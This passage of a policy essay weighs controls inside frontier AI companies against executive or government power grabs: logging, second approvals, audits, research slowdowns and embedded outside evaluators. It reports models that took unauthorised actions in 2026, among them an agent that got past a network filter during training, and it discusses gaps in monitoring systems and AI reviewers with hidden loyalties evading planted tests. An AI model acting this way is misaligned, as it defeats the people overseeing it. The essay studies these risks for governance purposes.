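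This is a strong objection to controls that depend on a judgement about legitimacy. During a disputed election, for example, a reviewer might have to decide which of two officials was giving lawful orders. The objection has little force against a log or a second signature, since these bind the company's own staff and apply whatever their politics. Planned Obsolescence also argues that private companies should not have the power of nation states, and concludes that the law should require such controls. Developers would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them to do otherwise. A third party would check that the developers complied. The company would then only be carrying out rules set by elected legislators.

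### When officials seek the power

The objection assumes that the people who run the state will protect democracy, but they are usually the ones who start to erode it. Davidson considers AI-enabled takeovers by heads of state a serious danger. In one of his scenarios, tension with China leads the United States to deploy military AI hurriedly, and the president insists that the systems obey him as commander-in-chief. Critics point out that he could use the systems to stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to overrule them. He then orders drones to clear protesters whom human soldiers might have left alone, and gradually starts to ignore the other checks on his power.

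Davidson thinks such an arrangement would violate the intention of the Constitution, but he is not confident that the text would forbid it, because the framers never considered an army of robots. This also limits the proposal to train models to obey the law, since a model trained to follow only lawful orders might follow these.

A company's own rules can therefore protect the public from officials as well as from executives. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the closest example so far. The company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Ghaffary and Eastland report that in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Three months later, another department issued the directive on Fable 5. There is no evidence that the directive was retaliation,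 and the government gave different grounds for each action. But a company that resists the government has a lot to lose.

Competition weakens this check further. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department within days of the department's breakdown with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, but a government that dislikes one company's rules can look for another supplier. A single developer's refusal mostly gives courts, legislators and journalists time to respond.

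A company executive and a president working together would be harder to stop than either alone, because each could disable the check on the other. The president could discourage federal investigators, and the executive could exempt the president's staff from the company's logging. Some of the conditions for this already exist. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the agency, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to Curi. Such an agency could still investigate AI companies energetically, as the FTC is doing, but it would be less likely to pursue an executive who was helping the president.

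State officials, courts, the European Commission and an opposition majority in Congress can all act without the president's approval. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. Trump can still act against such bodies. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But he would find it much harder to silence all of them than to dismiss one regulator.

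To work against both a chief executive and a president, a company's logs need at least one reader whom neither can dismiss. Logs that only the chief executive's subordinates can read do little against him, and logs that go only to a federal agency do little against a president who controls it.

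## Whether the controls slow research too much

Even if neither a chief executive nor a president could suppress a log, someone would still have to keep it, read it and answer questions about it. Critics can accept that power grabs are a real danger and that laws and public institutions leave gaps, and still object that controls inside the company would slow research by more than the protection is worth. Whether they would is the last of the four questions in the proportionality test. No published study appears to measure how much these controls would burden a frontier developer, so the best evidence comes from pathogen laboratories, an ordinary software company and the developers' own plans.

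### Risk reduction per unit of business pain

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, made the general argument in a personal account of the changes in February 2026. He thinks a company should look for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He believes that measures that burden a company heavily for modest benefits end up damaging safety, though he doesn't value business goals for their own sake.

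The people who care most about safety often do the extra work that controls create, which takes them away from more important tasks. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow it only formally and ignore its purpose. A wide range of people may also come to resent safety measures in general, including the useful ones.

Karnofsky gives protection against insiders as an example of an unrealistic goal. Some of his colleagues believed that Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he thinks was out of reach in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard even without one of its main projects, which limited how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that the company concentrated on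 protecting model weights and neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

He was writing about safety policy and model theft, not power grabs, so critics have to extend his argument. It applies well to any control meant to make insider abuse impossible. It is less damaging to a control that only makes an executive leave a record or find an accomplice, because such a control can be useful even if it can be beaten.

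Karnofsky also supports demanding safety work. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took cooperation from many departments. He thinks such goals work when they are ambitious but achievable, and he is enthusiastic about the company's newer roadmap, which includes monitoring insiders. As an Anthropic employee, however, he has an interest in rules that his employer can accept.

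Forethought, a proponent of the controls, accepts that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk, and that it seems difficult to design rules that robustly prevent coups without significant drawbacks. Proponents and critics therefore agree that these drawbacks matter, and differ mainly over how far a company can reduce them.

### Where the time goes

The controls slow research most obviously when a researcher has to wait for a second person's approval, since that person may be in a meeting or asleep in another time zone.

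Narrower access causes a different kind of delay. Someone who can't open another team's data has to ask for an extract, or may never learn that the data would have answered her question. The extreme version is a network with no connection to outside systems. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, after initial discussions, it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It postponed the first phase of the project from May to September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. Its doubts came from early discussions rather than a trial, and the networks were meant to keep out the world's best-equipped attackers, not to restrain executives. Still, they suggest that a company can't isolate its research and keep working at the same speed.

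Separation of duties duplicates work. If one team prepares the training data and another starts the training run, both have to understand the data well enough to spot a problem, and each handover requires a written explanation that a single team wouldn't need. Code review also duplicates work, because the reviewer has to work out what the author already knows.

How much monitoring slows research depends heavily on its rate of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have 20 sessions a day with a model, and the monitoring system wrongly flags one session in 1,000. That makes 20 false alarms a day. If each takes half an hour from a reviewer and half an hour from the researcher, the company loses 20 hours a day, equal to 0.25% of the researchers' 8,000 working hours. At one error in 100 sessions, the loss is 2.5%. Since real plots would be extremely rare, nearly every alarm would be false,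 and reviewers might start dismissing them without much thought.

The last burden is reluctance to experiment, which timesheets don't record. A researcher who wants to test whether a model can hide a loyalty may choose a safer subject if she expects a stranger to read the transcript and misunderstand it. This would most affect the people who study secret loyalties and guardrail-free models, and proponents of the controls need their research to make audits work.

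### Two hours of waiting

Waiting for approval is likely to slow research more than the work of reviewing does. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who work 40 hours a week, and each makes two requests a week that need a second person's approval. If each review takes 15 minutes, the 2,000 requests take 500 hours to review, or 1.25% of the researchers' 40,000 hours. If each request also leaves the researcher idle for two hours, the company loses another 4,000 hours, or 10%, which is eight times the time spent on reviews.

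How long people wait depends largely on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average time until a decision is

S / (1 − b),

where S is the average length of a review and b is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With S at 15 minutes, a reviewer who is busy seven-eighths of the time keeps people waiting for 15 / (1 − 0.875) = 120 minutes, the two hours in the example. A reviewer who is busy only half the time gives an answer in 30 minutes.

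A company can therefore lose less time by employing reviewers who often have nothing to do. If reviewers are busy seven-eighths of the time, 500 hours of reviewing requires about 571 hours of their time, and the total loss, including waiting, is about 11.4%. If they are busy half the time, the company needs 1,000 hours of their time, but waiting falls to 1,000 hours and the total loss is 5%. However, competent reviewers are usually researchers too, and a developer may not want to keep its scarcest staff idle half the time.

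The result depends even more on how many requests the rule creates. If only 100 of the 1,000 researchers ever need a guardrail-free model, the company loses 1% of its research time to two-hour waits instead of 10%. If the rule covered every fine-tuning run, and each researcher started ten a week, they would spend half their working hours waiting. Researchers would do other things while they waited, so the loss would be smaller than these figures, except when an interruption made them lose track of a difficult problem. Approving a whole project once, rather than each step, would remove most of the requests but would make it easier for a dishonest researcher to misuse the approval.

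### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The United States imposed controls on a whole field of research after someone posted anthrax spores in the autumn of 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an insider with authorised access, a scientist at an army laboratory. Under laws passed in 2001 and 2002, laboratories that held certain dangerous pathogens had to register, limit access to people with a legitimate need, and submit those people's names for a government security check. The rules covered more than 400 facilities at the end of 2012, according to *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015). Morse works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and co-chaired the committee that designed an earlier version of the rules.

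*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after these laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, for comparison. By most measures the regulated fields grew, with more papers, authors and newcomers each year. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although some people had expected it to. But author turnover was higher than in the comparison field, and the research funding spent per paper rose by a factor of about two to five.

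That rise overstates the effect of the rules, because papers on *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive. Morse reports that the number of papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax, from 14 to 6 for Ebola and from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*. The cost of a paper therefore rose by a factor of about 5.7 for anthrax, 2.3 for Ebola and 1.5 for *Klebsiella*. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

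Morse cautions that the rules alone cannot explain even this. Funding rose steeply after the attacks, and money spent on new laboratories or vaccines may produce few papers. The same laws applied to anthrax and Ebola, so the large difference between them also suggests other causes.

In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that all the researchers she spoke to complained about paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that in 1998 she got clearance for the most secure laboratory in about a month, whereas newcomers in 2010 waited six to nine months to start training in a less secure one. She accepted the rules as a condition of doing the work.

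This is the best evidence that controls on insiders can slow research severely, though it concerns government rules for physical samples. It suggests that AI companies should worry less about keeping a log than about forms that record trivial steps and clearances that keep people out for months. A recruit who waited nine months for clearance at a frontier developer might miss a generation of models. The controls proponents want do not generally require such clearances, but a company could easily add them in the name of security.

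### Code review when AI writes the code

Code review is closer to what AI researchers do, and proponents want several people to review all code used in a model's development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (batches of proposed code changes) from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study period, AI tools had written about 90% of the pull requests, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

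Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, doubling the load on each reviewer. After the company set its target, pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to completion, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

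The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and that with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Among pull requests that still received a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

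Critics can use these numbers to argue that mandatory human review would slow a developer whose models write most of its code, and that the burden would grow as the models improved. Proponents of the controls can point out that the company doubled its output without abolishing human review. But it did so partly by letting many changes skip that review, which a strict rule would forbid. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, although this measure would miss subtle faults and does not test for deliberate sabotage. The study covers one company that did not build frontier models, and its developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

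AI companies' public code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Companies may treat their private code differently, but both studies suggest that without a rule requiring it, human review tends to decline as AI does more of the work, and that keeping it would slow research more each year.

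### Eighteen days a year

Competition can make even a small delay seem unacceptable. A 5% slowdown amounts to about 18 days a year. In September 2026, that would have been enough to change which company was ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both models scored 53 on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

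These dates also show that a temporary lead may mean little, since the next release can reverse it. But they cover only releases, and the gap between what the companies had in-house may have been wider. A 5% loss of researchers' time need not slow progress by 5%, because experiments also depend on computing power, which a second signature does not use up. But if AI made research twice as fast, losing the same 18 days would set research back as much as losing 36 days does now.

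The more serious worry is that a careful company will fall behind a careless one. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He was discussing much longer delays than a second signature would cause. But his point is stronger for power grabs, because the company that benefits might be the one whose chief executive had refused any restraint. Anthropic's roadmap raises a similar concern about countries, as the company wants rules that do not slow AI development in democracies relative to autocracies.

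Proponents can answer that a company that stays ahead by leaving its chief executive unrestrained is not being careful about power grabs. A small loss of speed might even help, since Davidson thinks the danger is considerably lower when at least two independent developers have similar capabilities. This reply works only if the leader stays level with its rivals. If controls let one unrestrained competitor pull far ahead, that competitor would gain the exclusive access the controls are meant to prevent.

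Anthropic has accepted a delay of more than 36 days by putting off the training of its next model. This held up one project rather than permanently slowing the company, but it makes it harder to argue that a frontier company could never survive losing a few weeks.

Common rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, because they would delay every developer they covered by a similar amount. Karnofsky expects governments to find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried, and he thinks policymakers care a great deal about not slowing the industry. A company that showed how to run a control without slowing its research much could therefore help make that control a common rule. The rule would not bind developers in other countries, and its fixed costs would burden small companies most, as those of Sarbanes-Oxley did.

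### Checks that do not hold up the work

Much of the delay disappears if reviewers read the records afterwards. Forethought recommends this in addition to refusals and real-time monitoring. In the example with 2,000 weekly requests, reviewing them the next day would remove the 4,000 hours of waiting but not the 500 hours of reviewing.

The drawback of reviewing actions later, instead of requiring approval first, is that the reviewer can't prevent them. A reviewer who finds a tampered training run the next morning can still stop it and go back to an earlier copy of the model. If someone has sent a model without guardrails outside the company, the reviewer can raise the alarm but can't get the model back. Later review is therefore a good substitute for approval only where the company can undo the harm.

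AI can also do some of the reading, as Anthropic intends for its central records. The software company's experience shows that automated review can spread very quickly, but it does not always reduce people's workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey of developers with interviews, finds no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problems caused by the growing volume of code. Among the developers surveyed, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The results are correlations, and the interviews suggest that being overloaded leads teams to use AI review, so the study does not show that AI review fails to help.

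Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidental bugs. A person who plants a secret loyalty will try to make the code look innocent, and might have a capable model to help. An AI reviewer, like an AI auditor, could itself have a secret loyalty. Automated review probably makes logging much less work, because people need to read only a small part of the logs. It is a less convincing replacement for the second person who approves a change to a training run.

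### What weak controls cost in 2026

The comparison so far assumes that a company without these controls would lose no time. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost time in 2026 after their models took actions nobody had authorised. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

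A longer interruption may have begun after 20 September, when an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

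A control that takes up 1% of research time uses about 3.7 days a year. It would save about as much time as it uses if it prevented one complete two-week stoppage every four years. The pauses of 2026 stopped only part of the companies' research, so a control would have to prevent more than one such pause every four years to make up for the time it uses.

It is also uncertain how many of these incidents the controls discussed here would have prevented, since models caused them, not executives. Better monitoring is the control most likely to have helped, because OpenAI's monitors did not run on the evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Monitoring records could also expose a disloyal engineer. Requiring a second person to approve the chief executive's access to a model without guardrails would have prevented none of the incidents, but it would hardly have slowed research either,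 since it would mainly affect one person.

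## Whether the controls give too much power to those who run them

Requiring a second signature before the chief executive can use a guardrail-free model takes almost no research time, but it gives the second signer the power to refuse. Other controls create similar powers. Whoever reads the logs learns what colleagues are working on and what worries them. Whoever approves training runs can delay a rival's project, and the staff who protect the most capable models usually have access to them. Critics can argue that this moves power from executives, whom a board appoints and oversees, to security staff and reviewers whom few people outside the company could name. Under the proportionality test, that new power counts against the controls and might outweigh the protection they provide.

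Nobody appears to have published this objection to controls on power grabs in full, but Forethought, a leading proponent of the controls, has made part of it. It warns that if powerful, widely used AI systems always deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. The rest of the argument has to draw on the experience of intelligence agencies, police forces and banks, which have long given some employees access to other people's secrets.

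### Four ways the controls could fail

The simplest failure is an administrator who uses his access for personal ends. In September 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. One man looked up six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. Another listened to foreign women's phone calls for about five years, until one of them grew suspicious. Twelve cases is few for so large an agency, but the count includes only those the agency discovered. The Associated Press found in 2016 that police misuse of confidential databases had led to more than 325 dismissals, suspensions and resignations in three years. Someone who reads model logs at a frontier AI developer would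 have more revealing material than the NSA employees or the police had, because researchers tell a model what they are trying to do and where they are stuck.

A chief executive can also use the administrators against his critics. In 2016 the British bank Barclays received anonymous letters about a senior recruit, and its chief executive, Jes Staley, told the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them. The team got help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author. Regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job until 2021. The head of an AI company could use secrecy rules in a similar way. He might ask the administrators to cut full access to a new model from 200 people to 20 because of spies, and then to two because of a leak. They would be following the policy each time, and he would end up with exclusive access.

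Monitoring may also silence the people most likely to expose whoever runs it. In March 2014 the inspector general for the American intelligence agencies told Congress that CIA staff, during routine monitoring of government computers, had read emails between congressional staff and the office that handles whistleblowers, most of them about pending complaints. The inspector general worried that such monitoring would discourage people from coming forward. The Food and Drug Administration went further after suspecting a leak in 2010. It put monitoring software on the computers of scientists who had complained about its approval of medical devices, and captured their messages to lawyers, journalists and members of Congress.

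A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raised the same fear. The company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account, but staff who believe it will keep quiet even if it is wrong.

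The last danger is that an outside body, including the state, gains leverage over the company. American prosecutors allege that in 2015 a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi Arabia. A government with lawful, standing access to a developer's logs would not need to recruit an employee to learn which researchers oppose its policies or what unannounced capabilities the company has. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Such an agency could stop a reckless developer, but it could also hint that a release would go more smoothly if the company dropped its objections to a military contract.

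### The power to block and the power to command

In book XI, chapter 6 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguishes the power to command, which includes amending what others have ordered, from the power to block, which only cancels someone else's decision. He would let a king block legislation but not write it. He also wanted the legislature to examine how the executive carried out the laws, without the power to stop the executive from acting.

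Much of the objection does not apply to multi-party authorisation, because an approver can only refuse requests, and anyone attempting a power grab has to make a model do something. If the second approver conspires with the chief executive, the company is about as vulnerable as it would have been without the rule, except that it also has a false sense of security. Logging does create a new risk, because it produces an archive of colleagues' sessions that someone could exploit.

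| Administrator | Examine | Block | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver | The request and its stated purpose | Yes | Not formally |
| Log reader | Colleagues' sessions | No | Not formally |
| Internal auditor or outside evaluator | Whatever the company opens to them | Usually not | No |
| Board committee | Reports from auditors and staff | Sometimes, for example a release | Only through the full board, which can dismiss the chief executive |
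| Staff who manage access rights | Potentially everything | Yes | Often, because they can grant access to themselves |
| Whoever trains an AI reviewer | Potentially all that it reads | Yes, if its verdict is binding | Yes, over the reviewer |

Of the people who run the controls, those who manage access rights are probably the most dangerous, though arguments about boards and evaluators rarely mention them. A single technician can reach a great deal of sensitive material. Edward Snowden, for example, was a contractor with a system administrator's access when he copied a huge number of NSA documents in 2013.

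A veto can let its holder decide what gets done. Suppose a team has computing power for one training run this quarter and has drafted three plans. An approver who can refuse any of them without giving reasons can choose one by rejecting the other two. Delay can work as well as refusal if a competitor is about to release something better. An approver may also sell his veto. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could block all legislation, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do it.

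In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison argued that each branch of government needs the means and motives to resist the others, but he doubted that an absolute veto was safe. Officials might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions, and on extraordinary ones it might be "perfidiously abused". A second approver at an AI company could easily fail in both ways, by signing routine requests without reading them and then refusing to approve an audit that would embarrass his patron.

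A company can keep the power to veto requests from expanding by listing the grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and allowing an appeal to someone else. The approver also needs a deadline. If the company treats a request as approved when nobody answers within a day, someone plotting a power grab can submit one on a public holiday. Passing unanswered requests to another approver is safer.

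### What internal auditors can do

An internal audit department checks a company's controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices a developer would face in creating one.

Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or the company's governance. Tests of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly and can delay a release. In a systems audit, auditors check whether the logs capture what staff do and whether the limits on access work. Governance audits cover who decides and who can overrule whom. They are the cheapest and least disruptive, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented procedures for security incidents in 2017, when hackers exploited a known flaw that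 it had not patched. Auditors would have to examine both the governance and the systems to find out whether a chief executive can use a model without leaving a record.

The company also has to decide who does the auditing. An in-house team knows the business and keeps secrets inside it, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it sees less of daily practice, may sell the company other services, and needs access to sensitive information that would otherwise stay inside the company. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company controls the audit plan and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with that executive, who answers the specialists' questions about it. This arrangement protects secrets better than it prevents power grabs, because the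 specialists then depend on the word of an employee whom the chief executive may be able to promote or dismiss.

In other industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues think findings at a frontier developer may be out of date long before the next review, but more frequent audits take staff away from their work. They suggest extra reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks that run continuously. A predictable annual audit would leave an executive most of the year to misuse a model. Continuous checks would close that gap, but they would require new software that also needs checking.

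The hardest choice is how much information to give auditors. Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a rule exists, but to learn whether anyone obeys it, they need interviews, incident records and eventually the logs. That material would also do the most damage if it leaked, so Gomez and colleagues propose secure rooms, time limits and monitoring of the auditors' sessions.

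Their comparison draws on professional standards and examples, not measurements of which design works best. Research on ordinary companies suggests that pressure on auditors from executives is a common and serious problem. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America. About 55% said someone had directed them at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and about a third said they had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody. These are the auditors' own accounts, and the survey doesn't show how often they gave in.

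An internal auditor with direct access to the board can overcome that pressure. In 2002, WorldCom's finance chief asked Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, to postpone a review of the accounts. She continued the review, took her findings to the head of the board's audit committee, and exposed a fraud that the company first estimated at $3.8 billion. The committee was willing to listen, and the finance chief could not explain away the records she had found.

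### One log query

Suppose a researcher suspects that the chief executive has an unlogged account, and asks a model to help her draft a letter to the board. The head of security, who reports to the chief executive, searches her 1,200 transcripts from the past 60 working days for the word "board". He records the reason as a suspected leak. The same search would be proper if she had been copying the weights of a model without guardrails at night, so the safeguards have to stop abusive searches without delaying legitimate ones for long.

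The company could separate the people who keep the logs from those who read them. The keepers would store encrypted records that they could not open, and the readers could open records but not change or delete them. The head of security could still read the letter, but he could not erase his search afterwards, and the chief executive could not have his own sessions quietly removed.

Requiring two approvals to open a named person's records would do more. If a lawyer at the company would approve an improper request one time in ten, and a second approver is equally lax but decides independently, both will approve it one time in a hundred. If both depend on the chief executive for promotion, they will probably approve the same improper requests, and the odds stay close to one in ten. The second approver helps mainly when he has a different boss. For the genuine theft, the company could let one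 person open the records at once if the system automatically notifies someone outside the security department.

The FBI's experience suggests that even small hurdles prevent many careless searches. A court opinion published in 2023 describes an analyst who searched a foreign intelligence database for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then made staff select that database deliberately instead of searching it by default, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. Searches for information about Americans fell from nearly 3 million in a year to about 119,000. The rules do not explain the whole drop, because one cyber investigation had inflated the first figure.

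Logging who reads the logs would record the head of security's own search, but the record is useful only if someone checks it. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of searches at random. Someone who makes one improper search has a 5% chance of being caught, while someone who makes 50 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of being caught at least once. Random checks would therefore probably miss a chief executive who makes a single, carefully chosen search. A better check would compare the searches with the names of people who have made complaints. Whoever runs the complaints channel should do the comparison, because giving the security team a list of complainants would expose the people the check is meant to protect.

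Term limits would not affect this query, though they might make the head of security less likely to have become personally loyal to the chief executive. They can also backfire. In a 2015 study, Margaret Christ and colleagues found weaker financial reporting at companies that rotate staff through internal audit on their way into management. An auditor who hopes for a job from the people he audits has a reason to be lenient. A term limit therefore needs a rule about what the administrator may do next.

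Published rules would help the researcher more directly. If everyone knew that searches for complaints to the board were forbidden, the head of security could not pass his search off as routine, and the second approver would have a clear reason to refuse. The company can safely publish who may search, for what reasons, and who reviews the searches. It should not publish which patterns set off an alarm, because a plotter who knows them can avoid them.

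Splitting authority between inside and outside bodies would put one approval outside the chief executive's control. The outside reviewer could see the query and the stated reason without reading the transcripts, which would limit what he could leak or use as leverage. He might still struggle to judge whether a suspected leak was real, and he would need to be available at night.

The cheapest safeguard is a reporting channel outside the monitored system, such as a telephone line or website run by another firm, which staff can use from their own devices. Only this measure would leave the head of security with nothing to find. It would not have helped the researcher once she had drafted her letter on the company's model, so staff need to know about the channel before they have something to report. Staff who believe the company may search their phones, as Balesni says some at OpenAI do, may not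 trust even this channel.

### When AI reads the logs

Anthropic plans to have AI analyse its central records, and any developer with thousands of researchers would probably do the same. An AI reviewer could make monitoring less intrusive for staff, since no human would have to open any of the 1,200 transcripts unless the AI flagged it. But the people who train and instruct the AI decide what counts as suspicious across the whole company. A chief executive who ordered 20 human reviewers to overlook his account would create 20 potential witnesses, whereas he could give an AI reviewer the same order by adding one line to its instructions, perhaps without anyone else seeing it.

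The problem persists even if everyone acts in good faith, because rules are sometimes unclear. Forethought considers three ways for an AI system to settle doubtful cases. If it follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, they gain too much power, since they may have intentions that no other reader could detect. If it predicts how a committee would rule, the committee gains too much power, because a system trained to defer would accept even a baseless claim to run the government. Human officials would ignore such a claim from a supreme court. If the system relies on its own reading, it may accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test both the rules and the models beforehand on an enormous number of strange cases.

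People already disagree about how much authority to give AI. According to Yeni Şafak, Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei think humans should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic rejected that portrayal and said it trains Claude to preserve human control. For log review, the more cautious choice is to let an AI reviewer raise an alarm but have people decide whether to open a file or suspend an account.

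Administrators can test an AI reviewer for favouritism by planting fake violations. Suppose it flags 90% of those planted in ordinary accounts but misses all three planted in the chief executive's. An impartial reviewer would miss all three only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The test fails if the model can recognise fakes, an ability that would help a model hide a secret loyalty.

An AI reviewer from another developer would be safer, though that developer might learn the company's secrets unless the model ran entirely on the company's own computers. This option also assumes a comparable model exists. Planned Obsolescence warns that if none does, society may have to rely on one company's AI for protection against that same AI.

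Current monitoring systems are fallible. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research found more in a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR described in October. These systems watch for misbehaving models, not executives, but an executive could use a capable model to look for the same kinds of gaps.

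### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

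They would have desks, badges, company computers and much the same access as internal risk teams. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to the way bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees.

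The companies' first negotiating positions were less generous. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article carrying Reuters' reporting. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, and one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

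Anthropic's terms with METR, announced on 15 October, come close to the original proposal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the internal risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

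Other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review. A company that gives evaluators more rights after seeing their work gives them a reason to please it, though SecureBio may well ignore that incentive.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four evaluators are narrower still. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access Altman pledged, because the projects are brief and the evaluators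 cannot read the company's Slack messages. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

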